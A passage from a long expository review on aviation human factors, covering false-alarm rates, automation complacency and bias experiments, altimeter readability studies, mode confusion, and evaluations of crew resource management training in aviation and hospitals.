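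Parasuraman and colleagues presented their model as an objective basis for deciding what to automate, which is its most disputed claim. Jamieson and Skraaning, drawing on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of process control, wrote that human factors models had shown little value in predicting how well people and automation would perform, though the analysis they cited was still in preparation. They were responding to David Kaber, whose critique of such frameworks opened a journal's special issue, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. Even Sheridan was surprised at how seriously people had taken the levels. The model is useful for describing what a tool does, but a designer should not expect to predict performance from a tool's position on the scale.

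### Alarms for rare events

Alarms automate monitoring, and cockpits acquired many of them. Wiener and Curry counted 188 warnings and caution alerts on the Boeing 707 and 455 on the 747. Many of these alerts concern rare events, and even an accurate detector of a rare event will produce mostly false alarms.

Let *p* be the base rate, meaning the share of checks at which the danger is really present. Let *s* be the detection rate, the share of real dangers that set off the alarm, and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of safe checks that set it off anyway. The share of alarms that are true is then:

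*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

If *s* = 0.99, *f* = 0.01 and *p* = 0.001, then 100,000 checks include 100 real dangers, and the alarm sounds for 99 of them. It also sounds in 999 of the 99,900 safe checks, so only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are true, or about 9%.

Perfect detection would raise the share of alarms that are true only to 9.1%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.001 would raise it to about 50%. More reliable machinery lowers this share. If engineers make the danger ten times rarer and keep the same detector, the aircraft is safer, but only about 1% of alarms are true, so the crew has less reason to believe them.

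Wiener and Curry noted that people ignore alarms that experience has taught them to distrust. Responding can still be sensible when most alarms are false. If 9% of alarms are true, there are about ten false alarms for every true one, so responding is worthwhile if missing a real danger would do more than ten times as much harm as responding needlessly. An unnecessary climb does very little harm compared with hitting a mountain. But some responses are dangerous. At Denver in 1976, a DC-9's stall warning went off falsely just as the aircraft reached take-off speed. Both pilots had experienced false stall warnings before, but they could not be sure about this one. They abandoned the take-off, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway, injuring some passengers.

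A designer can reduce false alarms by making the detector less sensitive, but it will then miss more real dangers. If the false-alarm rate falls to 0.001 and the detection rate to 0.90, about 47% of alarms are true, but the detector misses 10 real dangers in 100 instead of 1. If crews respond to 95% of these more believable alarms, but to only half of the original detector's, they will respond to about 86 real dangers in 100 instead of about 50. The response rates are invented, but they show how a detector that misses more dangers could still make an aircraft safer.

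### A person backing up an aid

Designers often defend an imperfect aid on the grounds that a person will catch what it misses. The chance that both miss a problem is:

P(aid misses) × P(human misses, given that the aid misses)

Suppose, again for illustration, that the aid misses 5% of problems and a person working alone misses 10%. If their misses are independent, together they miss 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%. But if the person misses 60% of the problems that the aid misses, together they miss 0.05 × 0.60, or 3%, which is 30 problems in 1,000 instead of 5.

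The misses might not be independent, for several reasons. Some problems, such as a faint signal or an unusual fault, are hard for both the person and the aid to detect. The two may rely on the same faulty sensor, or the person may see only the information that the aid has selected. People may also check less carefully because the aid is there (automation complacency), or let its silence outweigh other evidence (automation bias). These causes have different remedies. A second sensor could help with a shared fault but won't make anyone look more carefully, whereas asking people to form their own view before they see the aid's advice might.

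This calculation also assumes that the person accepts every correct warning from the aid. If the person has learned to distrust the aid and dismisses 5% of its correct warnings, they miss another 4.75% of all problems (0.95 × 0.05), bringing the total to 7.75%. That is better than the person alone but worse than the aid alone, so the person is not working as a safety net in this example. They may still be worth having for other reasons, such as rejecting the aid's false alarms.

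Improving an automated aid doesn't always improve the joint performance of the aid and its operator. An aid's miss rate might fall from 5% to 4%, but operators might also come to trust it more and miss 80% of what it misses instead of 60%. Their joint miss rate would then rise from 3% to 3.2%. A large enough improvement in the aid would outweigh the extra trust. If the aid missed only 2%, the joint miss rate couldn't exceed 2%, even if the operator caught none of the aid's misses.

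Testing the aid and the person separately would give the 5% and the 10%, but not the 60%. To measure the 60%, an experimenter has to let people work with the aid, make it fail on purpose, and count how many failures they miss.

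## Laboratory and simulator experiments on instruments and automation

Fitts and Jones could not tell from their interviews how often pilots misread the altimeter or which design would be better. An experimenter can find out both by showing many people the same altitudes on different dials and counting the mistakes.

### Reading an altimeter

Grether published such an experiment in 1949. He printed pictures of nine instrument designs and asked 97 Air Force pilots and 79 male college students without flying experience to write down the readings. Fitts, who summarized the results, listed how often they misread the standard three-pointer dial:

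| Misreading | Example | Pilots | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value for a small scale division | 34,620 feet for 34,640 | 5.6% | 7.1% |
| Taking the next number before the pointer reaches it | 14,960 for 13,960 | 4.4% | 5.7% |
| Swapping two digits | 10,680 for 16,080 | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| Repeating a pointer's value | 28,820 for 28,020 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Leaving out a pointer | 700 for 10,700 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
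| Keeping the old number after the pointer has passed the next | 27,020 for 28,020 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Other | | 0.9% | 1.5% |

Pilots misread the dial about 17% of the time. Mistaking a small division typically causes an error of only about 20 feet, but the other errors, which occur in about 11% of the pilots' readings, are mostly much larger.

Pilots make the 1,000-foot error because the thousands pointer nears the next number before the aircraft reaches that altitude. At 13,960 feet the pointer is almost on the 4, and someone who reads it as 4 and adds 960 from the hundreds pointer gets 14,960. Pilots read the altimeter 1,000 feet too high about nine times as often as 1,000 feet too low, and most altimeter errors in the wartime accounts were also too high.

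The fastest and most accurate of the nine designs was a plain counter that showed the altitude in digits. The next best were a single pointer combined with a counter, and a moving tape. Grether had already argued in *Design of Instrument Dials for Ease of Reading* (1948) that larger or brighter dials would not prevent most serious errors, because people could see the instruments well enough but had trouble interpreting them. He expected a single pointer with a counter to eliminate most misreadings of the altimeter. Fitts suggested that the chance of a mistake rises with each separate step between looking at a display and knowing the value. The three-pointer dial requires three readings and a sum, compared with one reading for a counter.

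Pilots and students had trouble with the same designs. Across the nine designs, the correlation between the two groups' average scores was 0.99 for speed and 0.93 for errors. Fitts concluded that design often matters more than training for reading instruments. That seems right, because the differences between designs were much larger than those between pilots and students. The high correlations don't rule out a benefit from experience, though, and on the three-pointer dial the pilots made about a third fewer errors than the students.

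The altitudes and the readers were the same for every design, so this large effect came from changing the interface alone. A counter still may not be the best altimeter, because a pilot who is levelling off also wants to see at a glance whether the altitude is changing and how fast, and a moving pointer shows this better than changing digits. The best display can depend heavily on the task. In a 1947 experiment that Fitts described, when the value people needed was printed in the table, they solved 11.3 problems a minute with the table and 5.5 with a graph. When they had to interpolate twice, they solved 0.8 a minute with the table and 3.8 with the graph.

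White (1978), in *An Experimental Comparison of the Readability of Two Digital Altimeters*, compared a back-up altimeter proposed for the Australian air force's Mirage fighters with one that test pilots already found satisfactory. Both combined a pointer with a counter. On the satisfactory altimeter, the thousands digit changed quickly as the aircraft approached the next thousand. On the proposed one, the drum turned continuously, so two digits were usually visible in the thousands window. Twelve men with experience as pilots or navigators read each altimeter five times while using a small stick to keep a simulated aircraft steady. They took an average of 2.96 seconds with the satisfactory altimeter and 3.88 with the proposed one, and made two errors in 60 readings with the first and nine in 60 with the second. The difference in time was statistically significant, but the difference in errors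 was not. The proposed altimeter also had a smaller display, so the drum may not fully explain the results. Its advantage was that it would keep working if the aircraft lost electrical power.

Laboratory gains also carry over to flight only if pilots look at the part of the display that produced them. Spady, in *How a pilot looks at altitude*, reanalysed recordings of airline pilots' eye movements and found that the pilots seldom looked at the drum window of a drum-pointer altimeter, apparently because it was hard to read. Better designs must also be installed in aircraft. Australian Aviation's *Altimeter Errors* describes the fatal 1989 crash in New Zealand of a light twin-engine aircraft that still had two three-pointer altimeters, forty years after Grether's experiment.

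Psychologists at Cambridge ran similar comparisons on controls. In one, people used a lever to move a marker up or down. They made an average of 3.0 errors in 60 trials when pushing the lever up moved the marker up, and 8.0 when they had to push it down to move the marker up. With a second task to do at the same time, the averages rose to 4.2 and 11.9. Some writers assumed that in an emergency people would fall back on the movement that felt natural, even after long practice with the opposite one. Fitts found anecdotes that supported this but no experiments.

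### Watching for a rare signal

Monitoring an automated system can take hours, compared with a few seconds for reading a dial. Mackworth had already run the best-known experiment of the kind Viteles asked for in 1951. The Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could usefully search for submarines. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth described a task in which observers watched a pointer move around a blank clock face one step every second and had to press a key when it occasionally jumped two steps. Over a two-hour session, they missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

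Most of the decline happened early, and even tired observers caught most of the signals. But the clock test is an extreme case, because the signal was faint and brief and the observer had nothing else to do. Pilots usually have too many tasks to watch one display continuously, and in an automated cockpit they have reason to believe that the system is doing the monitoring.

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested this situation with 24 adults. The participants steered a symbol with a joystick and kept the fuel in two tanks at the right level, while the computer watched four gauges for malfunctions and corrected them. The researchers told them that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any malfunction it missed. There were 16 malfunctions every ten minutes, and each lasted ten seconds unless corrected.

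For some participants the computer's reliability was constant. It caught either 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block or only 9. For the others it alternated between 14 and 9 every ten minutes. Participants whose computer alternated soon caught more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed. Those whose computer was constant caught far fewer, and the gap grew over the two hours. In the last 20 minutes the researchers switched off the automatic monitoring. The constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up.

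This is automation complacency. The researchers had told both groups to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, yet the group that caught more malfunctions did not steer significantly worse. The constant-reliability group apparently could have checked the gauges more often, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that participants were sensibly concentrating on the tasks they had been told to prioritize.

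A computer that consistently missed 7 out of 16 malfunctions led to about as much complacency as one that consistently missed 2. The researchers concluded that consistency mattered more than the level of reliability. But each condition had so few people that they could easily have missed a moderate effect of reliability level.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) also found that when monitoring was the only task, people detected malfunctions very efficiently, however reliable the computer was. People can monitor fairly well when the signal is clear and they have nothing else to do. They do worse when the signal is faint and rare, as in Mackworth's test, or when other work competes for their attention and the automation seems to be monitoring the gauges adequately. CASA's description of humans as "notoriously unreliable" at monitoring is therefore too sweeping.

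According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, complacency affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does not overcome it.

### Following wrong advice

Some automated aids also tell the operator what to do. In the 1990s, Linda Skitka of the University of Illinois at Chicago and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA, studied two kinds of error that people make with such aids. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the aid did not report it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's wrong advice without checking other information, or despite other information that contradicts it.

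In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment with 80 students. They had to track a moving target with a joystick and respond when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a point on the map. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave wrong advice on another six. The researchers told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges were always accurate.

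Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it failed to report, while students without it missed an average of 0.18 (3%). The 41% corresponds to the invented 60% in the earlier example of a person backing up an aid. If the students' misses had been independent of the aid's, the students and the aid together would have missed about 0.2 events in 100, but they missed 2.4.

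Commission errors were even more common. On average, students followed the wrong advice 3.92 times out of six, and only one student never did. The students relied on the aid too much even though they underestimated its accuracy, which they put at about 82% when it was actually 94%.

Students with the aid did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7 for those without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right and lost about 6 on the 12 where it was silent or wrong. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) nevertheless treated the students' results as grounds for alarm about modern cockpits.

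The same figures give a rough idea of how bad an aid can be before it does harm. Let *g* be the average gain on an event where the aid is right, *l* the average loss on an event where it fails, and *q* the share of events where it fails. The aid improves the total score if:

(1 − *q*)*g* > *ql*, or equivalently *q* < *g* / (*g* + *l*)

Here *g* is 11.2/88, or about 0.13, and *l* is 6.2/12, or about 0.52, so the break-even point is a failure rate of about 20%. This assumes that students would rely just as much on a worse aid, which they might not, and that every event is equally important. If the aid tended to fail on the events that mattered most, it could do harm at a much lower failure rate.

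In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots of glass-cockpit aircraft in a simulator. The automation displayed a false message that an engine was on fire, while the other engine indications were normal. The pilots who received the message shut down the engine. Afterwards, many recalled seeing other signs of fire that had never appeared.

Taking a fire warning seriously is reasonable, since an airliner can fly on one engine and an uncontrolled fire can destroy the aircraft. The pilots' decision would be easy to defend if they had said they saw the contradiction and chose caution, but their false memories suggest that many never noticed it. Those false memories also make pilots' recollections less trustworthy as evidence, including the accounts that Fitts and Jones collected.

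In *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, Mosier argues that automated cockpits require pilots to rely less on intuition and more on analysis. In the fire example, pilots would need to check whether the message agreed with the engine's temperature and the other fire indications before acting on it.

It is less clear how to get pilots to check the automation. In the simulator study, Mosier and colleagues tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who reported feeling accountable anyway were more likely to check the automation and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only after the experiment, and it may simply mean that careful pilots check more and feel more responsible.

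Automation bias also persisted in two-person crews, both of students and of professional pilots, even when researchers trained them to verify the automation's output. How crews share work matters in other ways, as a 1979 simulator study of airline crews had found. Students who learned about automation bias and the errors it causes made fewer omission errors, so the conclusion of the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training and instructions cannot prevent the bias seems slightly too strong. Training can reduce it, at least for a while and in students, but not reliably enough for a designer to count on.

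### Knowing what the automation will do

A pilot can check the automation carefully and still misunderstand it. Flight management systems (FMS) have many modes, and the mode can change without anyone pressing a button. For example, if a crew sets the autopilot to descend to 5,000 feet, it switches by itself from descending to holding altitude when the aircraft gets there. If the crew later sets a lower altitude, the aircraft may stay where it is until they also select a descent mode. A pilot who thinks the aircraft is about to descend has mode confusion.

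In *Pilot Interaction With Cockpit Automation II*, Nadine Sarter and David Woods (1994) had 20 experienced airline pilots fly a simulated Boeing 737-300 in a scenario that included events chosen to test their knowledge of the flight management system (FMS). The pilots handled routine tasks well but had more trouble in unusual situations with little time, where some could not say which mode was active or predict what the system would do next. Sarter and Woods traced most of the difficulties to poor awareness of the current mode and to gaps in the pilots' understanding of how the system worked.

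This suggests that ordinary flights can hide a gap in a pilot's knowledge for years. A pilot who uses the same few modes on every flight gets no feedback about the others. Sarter and Woods deliberately chose difficult events, so their results do not show how often pilots get confused on normal flights. They also did not compare the FMS with an older cockpit, where pilots would have made other mistakes. Like the wartime interviews, their study identified a problem and its likely causes. Testing a remedy would require an experiment more like Grether's, in which pilots face the same situations with two different mode displays.

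Mode confusion has contributed to several accidents. It has different remedies from complacency, because checking the display more often will not help a pilot who misunderstands what the mode does.

### Which skills fade

Wiener and Curry reported that copilots lost flying skill on highly automated aircraft, and Bainbridge predicted that operators would lose knowledge as well. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested both skill and knowledge in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. They had 16 airline pilots fly routine and non-routine scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, with different amounts of automation switched on.

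The pilots' hand-flying and instrument-scanning skills were mostly intact, even though they said they rarely practised them. They had more frequent and more serious problems with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next on the route and recognizing instrument failures.

This partly reconciles Bainbridge's prediction with the observation that pilots who seldom fly by hand can usually still do it. Pilots may retain a well-learned movement after long disuse, while working out a position from several instruments seems to need regular practice. However, Casner and colleagues tested pilots at only one point in their careers, so they could not measure how much skill any pilot had lost. Pilots who learned to fly in highly automated aircraft may also have less skill to retain.

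Short periods of automation do not appear to harm later manual performance. In another experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues had 18 young adults do three tasks by hand for ten minutes, then with one task automated for ten minutes, then by hand again. Automating one task generally helped participants with the others, although the benefit shrank with practice. Participants showed no significant loss when they returned to manual control. Ten minutes of automation is very different from months on a highly automated aircraft, but the result gives some support to switching regularly between manual and automatic control.

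### More automation and rarer failures

In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation, which increases when a system takes over later stages of a task or does more within a stage. As the degree of automation rose, people performed better and had less work while the system was functioning, but they performed worse when it failed and had a poorer understanding of the situation. These losses were most likely when automation selected actions rather than only analysing information.

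In the earlier formula, a higher degree of automation tends to increase both *g* and *l*, so the meta-analysis does not show that a designer should prefer less automation. Even a small routine gain may outweigh a large loss at each failure if the system fails on one event in a million, but it may not if one failure can kill several hundred people. The result still gives designers a reason to consider tools that analyse and display information without recommending an action, especially where the recommendations would often be wrong.

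The automation in much of this research fails unrealistically often. The aid in Skitka's experiment missed an event or gave wrong advice about once every five and a half minutes, and the computer in Parasuraman's missed between two and seven malfunctions every ten minutes. An airline pilot may fly for years without a comparable failure, so we cannot use the percentages from these experiments to estimate how often pilots would miss one.

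It is hard to say whether the laboratory figures are too high or too low. People who have just seen several failures expect more, so they probably check more carefully than pilots whose automation has worked for years. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would persist at reliabilities between 99% and 100%, although the system they tested was never more than 87.5% reliable. On the other hand, students have less training than pilots and much less to lose.

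People can recognize a signal much more easily when they expect it. Fitts cites a 1939 study of road signs in which people who knew what to look for, and had unlimited time, recognized warning symbols from 800 feet or more, while drivers on an unfamiliar road called out similar signs at 200 to 400 feet.

White argued that laboratory tests could show which of two altimeters was easier to read, provided moving to a real cockpit affected both about equally. The same reasoning applies to comparisons of automation. A laboratory ranking of two designs is usually more trustworthy than the error rate measured for either, but the ranking can also change if pilots in flight ignore a part of the display that they had to read in the laboratory.

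Researchers can make an experiment more like real flying by giving each pilot one unexpected failure in an otherwise normal simulated flight, but each pilot then supplies only one observation. If 5 out of 20 pilots miss the failure, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 49%. Comparing two designs this way would take many more pilots, and the second failure would no longer surprise a pilot who tested both.

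## Crew resource management and whether the training works

Most of the experiments on dials and automation tested one person at a time. An airliner has a crew, partly so that each member can catch the others' mistakes. In the 1970s investigators found that some crews had failed to catch mistakes even though someone in the cockpit knew, or could have known, what was wrong. Airlines responded with crew resource management (CRM), training in communication, shared decisions and division of work. CRM changes neither the machine nor the interface, so it could also explain any fall in accidents that people credit to either.

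### Flight 173 and the NASA studies

On 28 December 1978, United Airlines Flight 173, a DC-8 carrying 189 people, approached Portland, Oregon, with a landing-gear fault that left the crew unsure whether the wheels were safely down. The captain delayed the landing for about an hour while the crew worked on the problem and prepared the passengers for an emergency. The engines ran out of fuel, and the aircraft crashed in a wooded suburb about six nautical miles from the airport. Ten people died, according to *United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas, DC-8-61, N8082U*, a summary by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

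According to the FAA's *McDonnell Douglas DC-8-61*, the crew said little about the fuel while they circled at 5,000 feet. The one exception came about 38 minutes into the hold, when the flight engineer warned that another 15 minutes would leave them very low on fuel. They stayed in the air for about 25 minutes more.

In its full report, which AVweb's *Close-Up* reprints, the NTSB blamed the captain for failing to monitor the fuel and to respond to what his crew told him about it. It added that the other two men had either not fully grasped how critical the fuel was or not managed to get their concern across. A better fuel display might have helped them grasp the problem, but not get their concern across. The board urged airlines to train captains to involve their crews in decisions and to train the other crew members to be assertive.

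NASA was already studying how crews worked together. Its researchers had interviewed pilots about near misses and found that many occurred after communication broke down and critical information never reached the captain, according to *The Transformation of CRM-based Training and it Effects on Aviation Safety*, a Purdue University student study by Rudari, Spence and colleagues.

For *A simulator study of the interaction of pilot workload with errors*, Ruffell Smith (1979) had 18 three-person Boeing 747 crews fly a complete trip. The first leg, from Washington to New York, was routine. After they left New York for London, the crews had to shut down an engine and decide where to land, while coping with a hydraulic failure, bad weather and a cabin attendant who asked for help at awkward moments.

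The crews made more errors on the harder leg, but the number varied greatly between crews. The increase was unrelated to the rise in their heart rates, so stress, at least as measured by heart rate, does not explain why some crews did so much worse. A lack of technical knowledge was also an unlikely explanation, since all of them were qualified on the aircraft. Clayton Foushee and Karen Manos later analysed the cockpit recordings and found that crews whose members told each other more about the state of the flight, and acknowledged what they heard, tended to make fewer errors.

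With only 18 crews, this correlation doesn't show that talking more prevents errors. Crews who are coping well have more time to talk, and better pilots may be better communicators. But the correlation did give airlines something they could try to teach. In June 1979, NASA held a workshop in San Francisco on managing the resources of the flight deck, which included people as well as equipment and information. United started the first US airline programme in 1981, and many other airlines followed by the middle of the decade.

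### What the courses teach

The US Navy's version, which began in the late 1980s, covers seven skills: decision making, adaptability, situational awareness, mission analysis, communication, assertiveness and leadership. Every naval aviator attends a classroom session once a year, and an instructor assesses their teamwork on a real or simulated flight.

Much of the training is practical. Before a flight or an approach, the captain briefs the crew on what they will do, what might go wrong and who will handle it. When something does go wrong, one pilot only flies while the other works on the fault. On Flight 173, this would have meant assigning one person to watch the fuel and call out the time remaining, so that the captain could think about the landing gear without losing track of the fuel.

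Assertive challenge is a way of disagreeing with a more senior person. A hint such as "we're getting a bit low" leaves the captain to work out what is wrong and what to do about it. Instructors teach copilots to get the captain's attention, state the problem, propose an action and ask for a decision, as in "Captain, we have ten minutes of fuel. I think we should land now. Do you agree?" Courses also teach captains to invite such challenges, since a copilot who gets a sharp answer is unlikely to try again.

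Crews practise all this in line-oriented flight training, where they fly a complete trip in a simulator in real time, much as Ruffell Smith's crews did, and have to deal with an unusual situation or an emergency. The instructor does not step in, so the crew has to handle the consequences of its decisions, and everyone discusses them afterwards. This is closer to the real task than a classroom exercise, because the difficulty on Flight 173 was keeping track of the fuel while attending to something else.

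The early courses drew heavily on management training and focused largely on personality and leadership style, and some pilots dismissed them as charm school. By the late 1980s, "cockpit" resource management had become "crew" resource management. The FAA issued guidance in 1989, training became mandatory for scheduled airlines, and courses expanded during the 1990s to include cabin crew, dispatchers and maintenance staff.

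Instructors also changed what they expected the training to achieve. At first they aimed to prevent error. Later they assumed that even good crews would make errors, and taught them to avoid those they could, catch the rest early, and limit the harm from any that remained. The next version, threat and error management, also covered threats, which are conditions outside the crew that make errors more likely, such as bad weather, a confusing clearance or a faulty indicator light. On Flight 173, the threat was the landing-gear fault and the error was losing track of the fuel. A crew trained this way would see the fault and ask what it was likely to distract them from.

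### Observing normal flights

In the 1990s Robert Helmreich's group at the University of Texas worked with airlines to develop the Line Operations Safety Audit, which collects data for threat and error management on what crews face on an ordinary day. With the crew's consent, a trained observer sits in the cockpit on a routine flight and records each threat and error, whether anyone caught it, and what happened next. The airline agrees not to use the notes to discipline anyone.

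The airline knows how many flights the observers watched, so it can calculate an error rate, which it cannot do from voluntary reports. The observers also record errors that the crew corrected within seconds or never noticed.

Crews may be more careful with an observer behind them, which would make the recorded error rates too low. The observer can see a wrong altitude on the autopilot panel but not a pilot's mistaken belief, so mode confusion goes unrecorded unless it leads to a visible action. Most of the observed errors are also harmless, so an airline that halves their number may have removed mainly errors that would never have caused an accident.

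### Reactions, learning and behaviour

Researchers usually sort evaluations of CRM by Donald Kirkpatrick's four-level scheme for evaluating training. The first level is reactions, or whether people liked the course. The second is learning, which covers knowledge and attitudes, and the third is behaviour on the job or in a simulator. The fourth is the effect on the organization, which in aviation means mainly accidents. There is less evidence at each higher level.

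O'Connor, Jones and colleagues (2012), in *An evaluation of the effectiveness of the crew resource management programme*, studied the US Navy's programme at three of the four levels. To assess reactions, they used 51,570 answers, collected over eight years, to the statement that the unit's CRM programme was helping to improve performance and safety. About 83% agreed, but aviators gave similarly positive answers to 85% of all the questions in the same survey, so they may simply have been inclined to agree.

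Fighter and attack crews, many of whom fly alone, were noticeably less enthusiastic about the training than other crews in the early 2000s, but they caught up after the Navy adapted the course to their kind of flying. Pilots apparently notice whether the training fits their work, although liking a course more doesn't show that they fly more safely.

The researchers also gave a short knowledge test to 172 aviators who had not prepared for it. The average score was 73%, but nearly half of them got the questions on situational awareness and decision making wrong. On a separate attitude questionnaire, aviators strongly favoured open communication, but tended to believe that they, unlike other people, were as effective in an emergency as at any other time. The researchers had to drop all four questions on rules and order because the answers were so unrelated to one another.

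None of this shows what the training achieved, because nobody tested the same aviators before they took it. Better evidence comes from studies that compare people before and after a course, or compare trained people with an untrained group. In 2008 O'Connor and other colleagues combined 16 such studies in a meta-analysis and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge.

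"Large" has a technical meaning here. Researchers express such results as an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between the trained and untrained averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary:

*d* = (trained average − untrained average) / standard deviation

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.8 means the average trained person does better than about 79% of untrained people.

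Two years earlier, Salas, Wilson and colleagues (2006) had been more cautious in *Does crew resource management training work?*, a review of 28 published accounts from aviation, medicine, offshore oil, shipping and nuclear power. Trainees generally liked the courses, but the results for learning and behaviour were mixed, both within and between industries. The two reviews are compatible, because a meta-analysis can find a large average effect even though some courses achieved little, and it can include only studies that report enough data to combine.

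The behavioural results come closest to what matters for safety, but many are weak evidence of how crews behave a year later. Earlier studies of Navy training averaged only 49 participants, nearly all of them helicopter crews or instructors, and the researchers measured them straight after the course. People will probably speak up when they have just learned to and know that someone is checking. Two studies of airline pilots found that the improvement in attitudes faded, in one case despite refresher courses.

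### The missing effect on accidents

O'Connor and colleagues also looked for an effect on the Navy's accident rate. They examined all 238 of the most serious mishaps involving fighters, attack aircraft and helicopters from 1997 to 2007. Each of these destroyed an aircraft, caused more than a million dollars of damage, or killed or permanently disabled someone. Investigators had found at least one CRM failure in 68.9% of them.

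To test whether the mishap rate had changed, the researchers calculated how many mishaps to expect each year if the rate per flight hour had been constant. They then simulated the 11 years 10,000 times, varying the yearly numbers only by chance, and compared the spread between years with the real one. Chance alone would often produce at least as much spread as the real numbers showed. For mishaps involving a CRM failure, the probability of this was 0.22 for fighters and attack aircraft and 0.09 for helicopters. The researchers concluded that there was no evidence of an effect on the mishap rate.

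This is weaker evidence against the training than it seems. The Navy had introduced CRM about ten years before the period began, and everyone received it throughout. The rate would have been steady whether the training prevented half of all crew-coordination accidents every year or none of them, though it would have been lower in the first case. The test could detect only a change during those 11 years, and the basic curriculum hardly changed.

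The study could have missed even a substantial change. Its percentages imply about 88 CRM-related mishaps among fighters and attack aircraft and 76 among helicopters, or seven or eight a year for each group. In a comparison of the first and second halves of the period, assuming equal flying hours, the rate would have had to fall by roughly half to give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

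A comparison with earlier years looks worse for the training. Investigators found CRM failures in 56% of mishaps from 1990 to 1996, and the share later rose. It increased from 46.5% to 62.9% for fighters and attack aircraft but fell slightly for helicopters, from 80.4% to 77.6%. It would be odd for teamwork to have deteriorated mainly in the aircraft with the smallest crews. Investigators may have learned to look for CRM failures in those aircraft, or other causes may have become less common.

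The obvious remedy is a control group, but none is available when everyone receives the training. O'Connor and colleagues considered withholding the course from some squadrons but thought this would be unethical, because published research supported the training. However, that research had mostly measured attitudes, knowledge and behaviour, and it was still unclear whether these lead to fewer accidents. Because the Navy could not have trained every squadron at once in the 1980s, it could have learned a good deal by choosing at random which ones to train first.

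Airlines have far fewer accidents to count. Suppose 20% of accidents would not happen without poor coordination, and training prevents half of these. Training would then reduce accidents by 10%. By the same calculation that gave 49 and 25 accidents for a display that halves the risk, a study would need about 2,800 accidents to have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction. Boeing counts 81 hull losses for the last ten years, and at that rate it would take about 350 years to reach 2,800.

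Researchers need less data if they count only accidents that involve poor coordination, but the result then depends on how investigators describe accidents. Rudari and colleagues did this by searching the findings of the US NTSB for words associated with CRM failures and dividing the matches by the number of departures. The rate rose for years after the first courses, peaked in 1997 at 10.1 accidents and incidents per million departures, and then fell. They credited the training with the fall and suggested that airlines had at first complied with the policy without putting it into practice.

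That is possible, but investigators who have heard of CRM are also more likely to write about communication and leadership, which alone could have produced the rise. As for the fall, Susan Baker of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues also found a 68% decline in airline mishaps involving poor crew interaction, but aircraft and warning systems improved in the same years.

### Hospitals as a better test

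Hospitals adopted CRM later than airlines, and only some of them did, so researchers can still compare trained teams with untrained ones. Deaths and serious complications are also far more common in hospitals than on airliners. If the training saves lives, the effect should be easier to detect in hospitals.

O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh (2014), in *A Meta-Analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training*, combined 20 studies of acute care, which includes surgery and emergency medicine. Their results differ in places from those of the 2008 meta-analysis, which covered several high-risk industries:

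| Outcome | 2008 meta-analysis | Acute care, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Positive | 4.25 out of 5 |
| Knowledge | Medium effect | Large effect (*d* = 1.05) |
| Attitudes | Large effect | Small effect (*d* = 0.22) |
| Behaviour | Large effect | Large effect (*d* = 1.25) |
| Accidents or harm to patients | Too little evidence | Too little evidence |

An effect of 1.25 means that the average trained person behaved better than about 89% of untrained people. Such a large change in behaviour is a little surprising, given that attitudes hardly moved. Doctors and nurses may have already approved of teamwork and mainly needed to learn how to do it, or observers who knew what the course taught may have given high marks for using its vocabulary. O'Dea and colleagues called for stronger research designs and more precise outcome measures.

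One of the larger comparisons of patient outcomes comes from US Veterans Health Administration hospitals. In 2010 Julia Neily and colleagues reported that deaths after surgery had fallen by 18% in 74 hospitals that had trained their surgical teams and by 7% in 34 that had not yet. The programme included checklists and briefings as well as the course. The hospitals were not randomly assigned, and the trained hospitals started with a slightly higher death rate, so they had more room to improve. Even so, the study is better evidence than anything on airline accidents, because it has a comparison group and counts deaths.

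A later randomized trial, reported by Annemarie Fransen and colleagues in 2017, was less encouraging. It covered 24 Dutch maternity units, half of which had sent their staff for a day of team training in a simulator. Over the following year and some 28,000 births, about 2% of women in both groups had one of the serious complications the researchers counted. Injuries to babies whose shoulders had become stuck during birth were about half as common in the trained units, but this was one result among several and could be partly luck. A trial of this size could easily miss a 10% improvement, but it is evidence against the idea that a one-day course will prevent a large share of complications.

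CRM training changes how teams behave, at least for a while, and it may save lives when it comes with checklists and repeated practice. It is plausible that the training has prevented many airline accidents, but no one has shown this directly.

### How training and interface design interact

For a crew member to correct a captain's error, three things have to happen. The crew member must notice the error, speak up, and persuade the captain to act. If *n* is the chance of noticing, *s* the chance that someone who has noticed speaks up, and *r* the chance that the captain then responds, the chance of a correction is:

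*n* × *s* × *r*

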